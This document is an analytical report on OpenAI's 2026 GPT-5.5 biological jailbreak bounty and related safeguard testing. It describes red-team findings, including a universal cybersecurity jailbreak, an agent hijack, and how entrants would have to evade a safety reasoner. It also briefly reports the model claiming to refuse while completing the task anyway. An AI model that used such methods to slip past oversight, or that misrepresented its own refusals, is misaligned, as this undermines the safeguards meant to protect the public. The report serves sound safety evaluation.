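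Expertise can also matter more than access to the safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before and after release, used early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how it was built, then attacked the released product. This work concerned computer security, not biology. CAISI's team found two flaws that seemed useless to an attacker until the team combined them with a way of hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

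The two kinds of access also support different conclusions. When UK AISI breaks the safeguards, OpenAI learns of a flaw it can repair, but not how likely an outsider would be to find it. If UK AISI had tried just as hard and found nothing, that would have been strong evidence of safety, because ordinary attackers have fewer advantages. A winning bounty entry would show directly that someone using the product could defeat the safeguards, but a contest without a winner would be weak evidence of safety unless OpenAI also reported how many people took part and how long they worked.

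## April 2026: GPT-5.5's biological capabilities and safeguards at launch

OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 system card on April 23, 2026, and announced the bounty in its biology section. That section has a good deal of information about the model's knowledge of laboratory work, but much less about how well the safeguards had withstood attack. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5.4, and used the safeguards it had described for GPT-5 in August 2025.

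### What the biology tests measure

Most of the tests OpenAI uses for this classification are about biology, because OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones. Four of the seven tests deal with experiments that have gone wrong, which is where a novice without experienced colleagues would most need help.

| Test | What OpenAI compares the score with | GPT-5.5's result |
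|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Median expert, 22.1 percent | Above |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Expert consensus, 54 percent | Below |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Expert consensus, 80 percent | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Expert at the 80th percentile, 36.4 percent | Shown only in a chart |
| General biochemistry | A rise of 30 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking | A rise of 1.35 points |
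| Picking out a working protein | 50 percent | 0.4 percent |
| DNA design | Beating existing software 80 percent of the time | 13.82 percent |

The virology test has 350 unpublished questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses. The questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for abilities relevant to biological misuse. Every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the median expert.

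For ProtocolQA, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from the research organization FutureHouse and removed the answer options, which makes guessing much harder. Each question describes a commonly published procedure with a serious mistake in it and the failed result, then asks for a fix. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience set the expert score, which no model in the comparison reached.

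OpenAI built the tacit knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. Some questions require tracking down the researchers who wrote particular papers or knowing people in the field, and others require having tried the procedure oneself. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts when OpenAI excluded refusals. GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with extra parallel computation, scored just above them at 81.67 percent.

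OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench to ask questions that can't be answered by searching the web. Scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own labs, substantially changing any that came from a publication, and wrote three questions about each. Twelve other experts then took the test. OpenAI charts the models' scores but draws no conclusion from them.

These expert scores are not directly comparable. The virology figure is the score of a typical individual expert, while ProtocolQA and the tacit knowledge test use a consensus of experts, which is usually a harder standard. GPT-5.5 could therefore beat most virologists on one test and lose to the experts on another, even if it were equally good at troubleshooting on both.

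The two design tests are further from a novice's needs. In the protein test, the model is given five very similar proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target. Prediction software rates all five as promising, but only one works, and the model has to find it using a computer, a browser and the predicted structures. OpenAI set its level of concern at 50 percent because errors compound over a long project.

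GPT-5.5 solved 0.4 percent of these problems within four attempts, which OpenAI interprets as minimal capability. Naming one protein at random on each attempt would do far better, hitting the right one at least once in about 59 percent of problems (1 − 0.8^4). OpenAI did not tell GPT-5.5 that only one answer was right, so the model may have kept naming several proteins, or none. The result is poor either way, but the format of the test may partly explain it.

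In the DNA test, the model redesigns 3,000-letter sequences so that certain gene-regulating proteins bind to them more strongly. OpenAI used 11 such proteins, with 50 starting sequences for each, and compared the results with those of Ledidi, a free design program. GPT-5.5 beat Ledidi less than a seventh of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did.

### Why High and not Critical

The High threshold covers helping novices with known threats, and the Critical threshold covers helping experts with new ones or completing the work without people. The troubleshooting tests are mainly relevant to High, and the design tests to Critical. GPT-5.5 was good enough at troubleshooting that OpenAI could not comfortably rule out High, but it was far below OpenAI's levels of concern for design. A model can score below the expert consensus on ProtocolQA and still reach High, because a novice can benefit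 from advice that is worse than a panel of scientists would give.

This reasoning is partly a reconstruction, because OpenAI explains why GPT-5.5 falls short of Critical in the card's cybersecurity section, but in the biology section it reports the scores and says only that it is treating the model as High. The evidence against Critical is also fairly thin, because both design tests are narrow and neither involves running a laboratory. OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out abilities the tests missed.

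### What SecureBio found with the filters off

SecureBio had access to two near-final versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9. OpenAI had switched off the biological content filters, so SecureBio assessed the model and its trained refusals without the moderation used in the product.

SecureBio reported a score of 52 percent for the later version on its 322-question Virology Capabilities Test. That was the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested, and the first time an OpenAI model had beaten every human expert who had taken the test. The same version scored 56.2 percent on molecular biology methods, 64.7 percent on work with especially dangerous human pathogens, and 53.2 percent on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It beat the experts on these tests too, although many had answered only some of the questions.

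SecureBio also tested the model on practical computer tasks. On a set of three, which included writing instructions for a laboratory robot, it outperformed the median expert but did not set a record. On a second set, which followed a protein-design project through nine tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability.

In some of those refusals, the model declined a task and proposed a safer alternative, but then included much of what the original task required. In some runs it said it was refusing, then finished the task anyway. Counting refusals can therefore overstate how much a model withholds. A contest avoids this problem if it grades the content of the answers, as Anthropic's did.

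Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions. The model usually recognized risky questions and answered with general concepts instead of practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much it helped novices, but that experienced people might still use the model to identify bottlenecks in their research and choose a direction. Even the safer answers occasionally contained dual-use information, and how firmly the model refused could depend on how the scientists worded the request.

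OpenAI's summary of this work in the system card is a little more favorable than SecureBio's own. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 had stronger guardrails than its previous leading model, while SecureBio describes the model's tendency to steer people toward safer answers as "consistent with" GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 refused fewer of the harmful prompts in SecureBio's 542-prompt refusal test than GPT-5.4 had, but SecureBio draws no conclusion from that because it had tested GPT-5.4 with the filters on. The same difference may help explain why GPT-5.4 refused 35 percent of the questions on dangerous pathogens and GPT-5.5 refused only 0.1 percent. These results don't show that GPT-5.5's guardrails were weaker, but the evidence that they were stronger seems to come mostly from 22 hours of conversation.

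More importantly for the bounty, SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model. Partly because it was unsure whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user, it concluded that GPT-5.5's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work "remains a critical biosecurity consideration." Repeated refusals and bans are also least likely to stop experts.

### CAISI's comparison with GPT-5

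OpenAI gave CAISI, the US government's testing center, a version of GPT-5.5 close to the one it released and another that refused fewer biological requests. Working with other parts of the government, CAISI examined whether these versions could give biology experts technical help in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It found no broad increase in such capabilities over the "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to answer without refusing.

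This is mildly reassuring, but OpenAI had already classed GPT-5 as High, so a model no more capable than GPT-5 would still need the safeguards. The word "broad" also allows for improvement in particular areas. SecureBio's record virology score does not contradict CAISI's finding, because a model can answer more test questions without becoming noticeably more useful to a specialist.

### OpenAI's attacks on its own safeguards

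Before launch, OpenAI had expert red-teamers try to get past the biological safeguards. They used prompts and grading rubrics, some written by OpenAI and others by the experts, to probe for the most serious kinds of biological assistance. With sustained effort, they produced what OpenAI calls model-level failures, in which the model's training did not stop it from giving forbidden help. The safety reasoner, the slower model that checks flagged content, identified the high-priority jailbreaks. The safeguard stack, as configured at launch, blocked every severe jailbreak that the red-teaming campaigns had found and verified.

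These results suggest that the contest would mostly test moderation. Experts could already get past the model's refusals at least some of the time, so the harder part for an entrant would be doing so without the safety reasoner detecting it.

OpenAI's claim about the launch configuration covers only attacks that OpenAI already knew about, which a developer can usually block. OpenAI gives no figures that would help estimate how long a new team would need to find an attack that the safety reasoner misses. It does not report how many people took part, how long they worked, how many jailbreaks they submitted, whether any of the jailbreaks was universal, or how often the model or the safety reasoner failed. It disclosed more about GPT-5, including the size of one campaign and the safeguards' error rates.

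Zvi's commentary on the card, *GPT 5.5*, called it "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer documents. That seems fair for the biological safeguards. OpenAI updated the card the next day with more about safeguards in the API, the service through which other companies use the model, but did not change its account of the biological testing.

### A universal jailbreak in cybersecurity

The card's most specific jailbreak result concerns cybersecurity rather than biology. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, and also in longer sessions where the model carries out a series of actions. Expert testers took six hours to develop it.

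OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but the institute's testers could not check whether the final setup stopped the attack because the version OpenAI gave them had a configuration problem. The launch configuration blocked all the severe cybersecurity jailbreaks that OpenAI's outside red-teamers had verified. This is some evidence that it was more robust, but it does not replace a retest by the people who had broken the earlier version.

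The two sets of safeguards protect the same model, and both pass conversations through a topical classifier to a safety reasoner. A technique that fools one reasoner might well help an attacker fool the other, but this doesn't establish that someone could break the biological safeguards in six hours too.

But the reasoners apply different policies, and the cybersecurity policy has to allow more legitimate dual-use work, such as finding flaws in one's own software. The biological safeguards had also been in use since July 2025, and UK AISI had helped to strengthen them, while OpenAI was still expanding the cybersecurity safeguards for this launch. The six-hour result makes a universal biological jailbreak somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't show how long one would take to find. OpenAI does not report a comparable UK AISI test of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards.

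### What a model adds at the laboratory bench

The danger of a successful jailbreak depends on what an attacker could do with the answers, and high test scores are an uncertain guide to that. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. But nobody knew whether a novice could use o3's answers to run successful experiments.

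The largest attempt to find out is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five harmless tasks resembling the steps scientists take to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

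The main measure was completion of all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed them. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant, at 79.7 percent compared with 62.5 percent. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

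Only nine people completed the sequence, so the headline result is weak evidence by itself. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the evidence from all five tasks after the fact, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, or even some harm, but makes a very large benefit unlikely for these models and users.

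Forecasters had overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much the models would help them. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues give the forecasters' predictions for the central sequence as 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it.

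One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text cannot teach. A later analysis of the trial by SecureBio and the research organization RAND suggests that this is only part of the explanation. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examines a task in which the AI group had to choose DNA fragments from a supplied set and join them. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many had requested several fragments, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

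That is a success rate of 41 percent at the bench, compared with 16 percent for the whole AI group. The higher figure probably overstates the novices' ability, since those who chose well may also have been more careful in their lab work. Still, many participants failed on a problem that a computer could have solved, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they think a new trial could find a larger effect.

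*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of purely computer-based problems related to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87), a far bigger difference than OpenAI found in its one-hour quizzes with ChatGPT agent. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice might have gained more.

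UK AISI reported a similar advantage for planning in 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. It also reported that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI help. These findings are more worrying than Active Site's, though the laboratory result doesn't by itself show that AI made novices more likely to succeed.

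The smaller laboratory trials are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several of them. Anthropic's trial had eight participants and found no evidence that AI helped. The Los Alamos experiment with insulin-producing bacteria had ten participants, five in each group. Its results leaned in favor of AI, but the sample was far too small to support a conclusion.

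Complete beginners may also be the wrong people to study. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. OpenAI's definition of a novice includes people with this training. About half of Active Site's participants studied a biological science, but its subgroup comparisons found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit. Those comparisons covered only cell growing, where there were enough successes to analyze.

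Active Site's trial helps estimate how much a jailbreak would help an attacker, because its AI group used models with their safety classifiers turned off. The participants were like attackers who had already got past moderation, and their gains in the laboratory were modest. A real attacker might gain less, since Anthropic's researchers found that some jailbreaks make a model less accurate. But an attacker using GPT-5.5 might gain more, because it is newer and would probably make fewer of the errors that held the 2025 participants back. The attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided.

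Users may have had little need for a jailbreak to get answers to some questions. In Zhang's study, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Those participants used several developers' models from 2025, so the result does not show how GPT-5.5 would have responded.

None of these laboratory trials used GPT-5.5 or any other 2026 model, and newer evidence is coming slowly. In November 2026 the AI developer Reflection reported a small trial comparing how well its model and a competitor, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. The participants did no laboratory work, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the result as not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, are still at an early stage.

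## April 2026: the rules of the GPT-5.5 bounty

OpenAI opened applications for the bounty on the morning of April 23, the day it released GPT-5.5, and listed the terms in six short items on its application page. It also published an announcement page that day, but has since replaced the text with a description of the July version of the program. The application page and news reports from April are now the best record of the original rules.

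### GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop only

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that writes and runs code to reach a goal set by its user. The desktop app came out for Macs in February 2026 and for Windows on March 4. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) describes it as "a command center for agents", where one person can direct several at once, each in its own thread. By default, an agent can edit files only in the folder or branch where it is working and must ask before running commands that need wider permissions, such as network access.

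The bounty tested biological safeguards in Codex, a coding tool that by April could do much more than write code. A week before the bounty opened, OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced that the app could operate other programs on a Mac by clicking and typing, generate images and remember things from earlier sessions. More than 3 million developers were using Codex every week.

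The restriction excluded most of the places where people could use the model. According to *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), OpenAI released the model to paying ChatGPT users and Codex users at launch and added it to the API a day later. On a strict reading, the rule also excluded the versions of Codex that ran on the web, in a command-line tool and inside code editors. GPT-5.5 Pro was also outside the contest.

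OpenAI said at launch that API deployments "require different safeguards", so a result from Codex Desktop would not necessarily apply to the API. The bounty terms did not specify whether Codex had the same biological safeguards as ChatGPT.

The product also changed during the contest. Vaughan (2026) recounts in *After the Merger* that OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app on July 9. In *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, OpenAI told existing users that updating Codex would turn it into the new app, which had Codex alongside ordinary chat and a feature called Work. The same day, with 18 days of testing left, OpenAI promised to keep the original scope until the end, but did not mention the merger. Codex inside the new app presumably still counted, since entrants who had updated had nothing else to test.

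### One prompt, five questions

To win the full prize, an entrant needed a single universal jailbreaking prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five biosafety questions.

In the system card, OpenAI described the task slightly more loosely, as solving the challenges with "a single jailbreak strategy." A strategy might allow an entrant to adjust the wording between questions, which a single prompt seems not to. OpenAI offered the prize on the application page, so the narrower wording there probably governed. The difference can decide a contest. In Anthropic's public demonstration, one participant's jailbreak was only borderline universal, partly because it needed substantial changes for some questions.

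OpenAI kept the five questions secret. The heise online article *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* described them as questions the model would never normally answer because the answers could be dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI also published no standard for how complete or accurate an answer had to be, although Anthropic had disclosed one for its invited bounty.

### A clean chat and no moderation

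As in 2025, the prompt had to work from a clean chat. This made a claimed win easier to check, because OpenAI's staff could test the prompt in a new conversation.

The meaning of a clean chat is fairly obvious in an ordinary chatbot but less so in Codex, which can also use its memory of earlier sessions, project files and saved instructions that OpenAI calls skills. The published terms did not specify whether entrants had to clear or switch off any of these. OpenAI may have clarified this privately with accepted entrants.

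Entrants also had to get the answers "without prompting moderation", a condition carried over from the GPT-5 contest. OpenAI did not define the phrase. Read literally, it would have required entrants to hide that the conversation was about biology, because the topical classifier is supposed to flag any conversation on that subject, even a harmless one. OpenAI more likely meant that no check should flag the content as forbidden.

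### $25,000 for the first full success

OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first true universal jailbreak to clear all five questions. It promised nothing to a second researcher who cleared them with a different prompt, even though that prompt might expose a separate weakness.

OpenAI said it might, at its discretion, make smaller awards for partial wins. It did not say how large these would be or how many answers would qualify, and the application page lists the value of an award as $0 to $25,000. In Anthropic's invited bounty, by comparison, payments rose with the number of questions answered.

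### Vetting, accounts and the NDA

OpenAI invited trusted biological red-teamers from a vetted list and reviewed applications from newcomers with experience in AI red-teaming, security or biosecurity. According to Cyber Security News' *GPT‑5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Strengthen Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026), the application form asked for a name, an affiliation and the applicant's experience. OpenAI accepted applicants on a rolling basis, and those left out of the first group remained in consideration for later ones without reapplying. Accepted participants joined a dedicated platform for the bounty.

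Some vetting is hard to avoid in a contest like this, because a winner would have five answers that OpenAI wants nobody outside its approved institutions to have, and perhaps some that it wants nobody to have. OpenAI did not publish its vetting criteria beyond the broad fields of experience.

Entrants and their collaborators needed existing ChatGPT accounts, which they would have needed anyway for the testing because Codex uses the ChatGPT login. The mention of collaborators suggests that people could work in teams, as OpenAI had expressly allowed for one of the 2025 prizes.

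Everyone accepted had to sign an NDA covering prompts, completions, findings and communications. Prompts are the attack itself, and completions are the model's answers, which might contain hazardous biology. Findings and communications are broader. On a plain reading, they include an entrant's conclusions about how well the safeguards work and anything that passed between the entrant and OpenAI. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* (2026) noted that researchers could not publicly share a successful jailbreak. The NDA would also seem to prevent a researcher who tried for three months and failed from describing the attempt.

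### The dates

Applications ran from April 23 to June 22, and testing ran from April 28 to July 27. Heise online and Cyber Security News gave the two periods separately, but some other news reports merged them.

The application and testing periods overlapped for eight weeks, so researchers accepted earlier had more time to test. The first group had up to 91 days. Someone OpenAI accepted on the last day of applications had about five weeks, and by then another entrant might already have won the only guaranteed prize.

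OpenAI opened testing five days after releasing GPT-5.5, much sooner than in 2025, when it waited 12 days for ChatGPT agent and 40 for GPT-5. It also announced an end date for the first time.

### What changed from the 2025 contests

The terms below come from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 announcements and the April 2026 application page. The 2026 testing dates and application form details come from press reports.

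| Term | ChatGPT agent, 2025 | GPT-5, 2025 | GPT-5.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop |
| Questions | Ten, biology and chemistry | Ten, biology and chemistry | Five, biology |
| Must avoid moderation | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Prize for one prompt that clears every question | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Prize for clearing every question with several prompts | $10,000 | $10,000 | None |
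| Application | Track record and 150-word plan | Track record and 150-word plan | Experience |
| Applications open | July 17 to 29 | August 25 to September 15 | April 23 to June 22 |
| Testing | From July 29 | From September 16 | April 28 to July 27 |

OpenAI cut the number of questions from ten to five and kept the top prize the same. That would make the contest easier if the questions were equally hard, but OpenAI has published neither set, and five difficult questions could easily be harder than ten of mixed difficulty.

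OpenAI removed chemistry from the challenge even though it classed GPT-5.5 as High in both biology and chemistry. In 2025, a prompt that defeated only the chemical safeguards would have counted toward the prize, at least on the chemistry questions, but it would not count under the 2026 rules.

The GPT-5.5 bounty dropped the $10,000 prize, so a team that answered every question using several prompts could receive only a discretionary award. The bounty covered a single product, as the ChatGPT agent contest had. Its scope was narrower than that of the GPT-5 contest, which named a model without limiting it to one product.

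OpenAI did not explain in the application page or the system card why it changed the challenge and prizes, lengthened the application period, or dropped the 150-word plan. The April news reports don't include an explanation either.

### The stated purpose

OpenAI said in the system card that it wanted to use the contest to learn whether a reproducible universal jailbreak existed after deployment, and to "rapidly mitigate" any that entrants found.

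OpenAI ran the bounty after deployment, so entrants attacked the system that customers were using. A successful prompt would have revealed a weakness in the product, but anyone else who found it could also have used it until OpenAI finished a fix. OpenAI did not commit to a deadline for fixing what entrants found. In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, invited participants attacked an unreleased prototype instead.

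The GPT-5.5 system card describes the bounty at the end of its discussion of biological capability tests and does not mention it in the passage on biological safeguards. Unlike the 2025 system cards, it does not cite the bounty as a reason to accept the remaining risk of a universal jailbreak.

OpenAI called the program "public" in the same paragraph that limited it to researchers selected by invitation and application. It was public in that OpenAI announced it openly and anyone with relevant experience could apply, but entry, the questions and the findings were restricted. A month earlier, OpenAI had described its previous contests of this kind as private.

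### The Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026

That description appeared on March 25, when OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty, which is open to the public. It pays for reports of ways to misuse OpenAI's products that could cause real harm but aren't conventional security flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*, the program runs on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bug bounties, alongside the Security Bug Bounty that OpenAI has run since April 2023. The teams behind the two programs can pass reports to each other.

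Much of the Safety Bug Bounty concerns agents. It covers prompt injection, for example, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak data or take a harmful action. OpenAI requires such an attack to work at least half the time. For the GPT-5.5 bounty, it asked for a "reproducible" jailbreak but published no minimum success rate.

Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI gives the examples of getting a model to use rude language or to return information that is easy to find with a search engine, but the exclusion is general. OpenAI directs researchers interested in jailbreaks to the private campaigns it occasionally runs on particular kinds of harm. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

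Because of this division, a researcher who had a biological jailbreak in late March had few options. Applications for both 2025 contests had closed long before, and OpenAI opened the GPT-5.5 contest only four weeks later.

The public program covers one of OpenAI's biological safeguards, account bans. OpenAI relies on bans to stop attackers who get past its other biological safeguards, and the program accepts reports of ways to evade account restrictions, suspensions and bans. Someone outside the bio bounty could therefore use Bugcrowd to report a general way around a ban, but not a way past the model's refusals or its moderation.

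The $25,000 bio prize falls between the maximum rewards for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty ($7,500) and its Security Bug Bounty ($100,000), as reported by Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Typical payments in those two programs are much smaller than the maximums. Within days of the March launch, Bugcrowd listed two rewarded safety reports, averaging $500, and 417 rewarded security reports, with a recent average of about $591.

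## What the prize, the secrecy and the five questions can show

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The results cover models released up to October 2025, so they do not include GPT-5.5. But OpenAI also thinks any model probably has universal jailbreaks, and the contest was never likely to prove that GPT-5.5 had none. It could more usefully have shown how much work a universal jailbreak takes and how many forbidden questions one prompt can get the model to answer, but the rules limit what anyone can learn about either.

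The rules drew news coverage in April but little published debate. Searches in December 2026 found no detailed assessment of them by a named biosecurity researcher published while the contest was running. Zvi mentioned the bounty without judging its terms. He presumed that many jailbreaks remained undiscovered but still thought the safeguards were worth having, because making an attack annoying enough stops most people most of the time.

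### Clearing all five questions

If a prompt has the same chance, q, of getting an answer to each forbidden question, and success on one does not affect its chance on the others, it will get answers to five questions with probability q^5 and to ten with probability q^10.

| Chance per question (q) | Clears five | Clears ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% |

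If the questions are equally hard, a five-question contest is easier to win than the ten-question contests of 2025. A win is also weaker evidence that the prompt works reliably. A prompt with a q of 0.55 would clear five questions about 5 percent of the time, so by the usual 95 percent standard a perfect score supports only a q above roughly 0.55. A perfect score on ten questions supports a q above roughly 0.74. An attacker who needed fifty answers and had a prompt with a q of 0.55 would fail to get about 22 of them and would have to design new prompts.

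Even 0.55 is too high if an entrant tries many prompts and submits the best one. If fifty unrelated prompts each work on half of all forbidden questions, there is about an 80 percent chance that at least one works on all five questions, but only a 5 percent chance that one works on ten. Real entrants instead revise a prompt until it works on the questions they have, which may fit it to those questions and no others.

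Real questions are not independent either. Attempts at five questions about the same procedure would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, five successes would provide no more evidence than one, and one success supports only a q above 0.05.

The questions may also differ greatly in difficulty, as they did in Anthropic's invited bounty. One hard question can decide the contest almost by itself. A prompt that works 90 percent of the time on four questions and 5 percent of the time on the fifth clears all five about 3 percent of the time, about as often as a prompt that works half the time on every question. A question that the model answers without a jailbreak would add nothing to the test, and the AI Security Institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests that way.

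A good defense of the short list is that OpenAI's staff can try a winning prompt on as many other forbidden questions as they like. A run of 29 successes on independent new questions would support a q above 0.9. The five contest questions then only have to screen out weak entries, and a short list leaves fewer dangerous answers on an entrant's computer. OpenAI used a similar screen when four private red-teaming organizations attacked GPT-5.6. An attack first had to produce forbidden output on several examples, which OpenAI calls a "first pass heuristic", and OpenAI then tried it on longer tasks. The longer tasks it names are in cybersecurity, and OpenAI has not said whether it would test a winning biological prompt in a comparable way.

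A follow-up test would also need to check the quality of the answers. The institute warns that a model's compliance with a request may be a poor guide to risk, because the answer could be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use. Jailbreaks vary greatly in how much they reduce a model's accuracy. Two that Anthropic's researchers tried on Claude Opus 4 made the model much less accurate, but the best attack from OpenAI's automated search against GPT-5.6 hardly affected accuracy. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6 percent without the jailbreak.

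### When nobody wins

If 30 equally able people enter and all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on each person's chance of success is just under 10 percent, because at 10 percent, 30 failures in a row would happen only about 4 percent of the time. If the true chance were at that bound, another 30 people of the same ability would have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one winner. To bring the bound down to 1 percent, about 300 people would have to fail.

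The calculation should include only people who made a serious attempt. About 45 percent of the people Anthropic invited to its first bounty were active. If the same share of 30 accepted researchers had been active, the calculation would include about 14 people, and the upper bound would be 19 percent. Testers also differ in ability, so a group of 30 could fail because nobody in it had the one skill needed.

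Hours of work are more informative than a count of people. If testers find a universal jailbreak once every m hours on average, and their chance of finding one stays constant, the probability of finding none in T hours is e^(−T/m). This probability is 5 percent when m is about T/3. Anthropic's invited bounty produced no universal jailbreak in an estimated 4,720 hours, so by this reasoning its participants would have needed at least 1,600 hours on average to find one. The low end of Anthropic's estimated hours gives about 1,100.

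A single win would allow only a rough estimate of how many hours a jailbreak takes. If ten people worked 50 hours each and one of them succeeded, the best estimate would be one jailbreak per 500 hours, but the 95 percent interval would run from about 90 hours to almost 20,000. Outsiders would still learn more from that range than from the news alone that somebody had won.

Outsiders cannot do any of these calculations for the GPT-5.5 contest, because OpenAI did not say how many testers, hours or winners there were when it announced the larger prize and the standing program in July. It had not promised to publish those numbers. Its stated aim was to find jailbreaks and fix them quickly, which a bounty can do without measuring anything. The missing numbers would become a serious problem if OpenAI began to cite the lack of a winner as evidence that the safeguards worked.

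### How long experts take

The best public measurements of difficulty come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose experts record how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. The newest biological figures appear to be AISI's for two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes because an already public attack worked on it. The second required a new universal jailbreak and took more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

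The seven-hour result doesn't necessarily conflict with the 1,600 hours from Anthropic's bounty. The systems may have been quite different, and the definitions of success differed. UK AISI's testers also attack safeguards professionally, and developers often let them see how the safeguards work, so they could accomplish in an hour what would take a typical bounty entrant many hours.

Time is also a crude measure. UK AISI's Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, called it "a pretty rough metric" and said the institute was working on better ones. On one model, his team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

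Davies attributed most of the improvement to the effort companies put into safeguards, and much less to models becoming more capable. In a competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted attack. GPT-5.5's greater ability alone is therefore little reason to expect it to be harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.

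Newer evidence is mostly about cybersecurity, where UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. Zvi argued that after OpenAI fixed the flaws the institute found, an equally skilled attacker would probably need only modestly more time to find another. That seems a sensible default if a developer patches one attack at a time. It may be too pessimistic if the developer adds a new layer of protection, as several companies did before the institute recorded a jump from 10 minutes to seven hours in the time needed to break safeguards.

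Automation could lower the figures again. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does much of the searching, hours of expert time understate the resources an attack requires.

### What $25,000 buys

The $25,000 prize was generous if GPT-5.5's biological safeguards were about as hard to break as those of the second system UK AISI described, and if an entrant could work as fast as UK AISI's experts. For seven hours of work, it comes to about $3,600 an hour.

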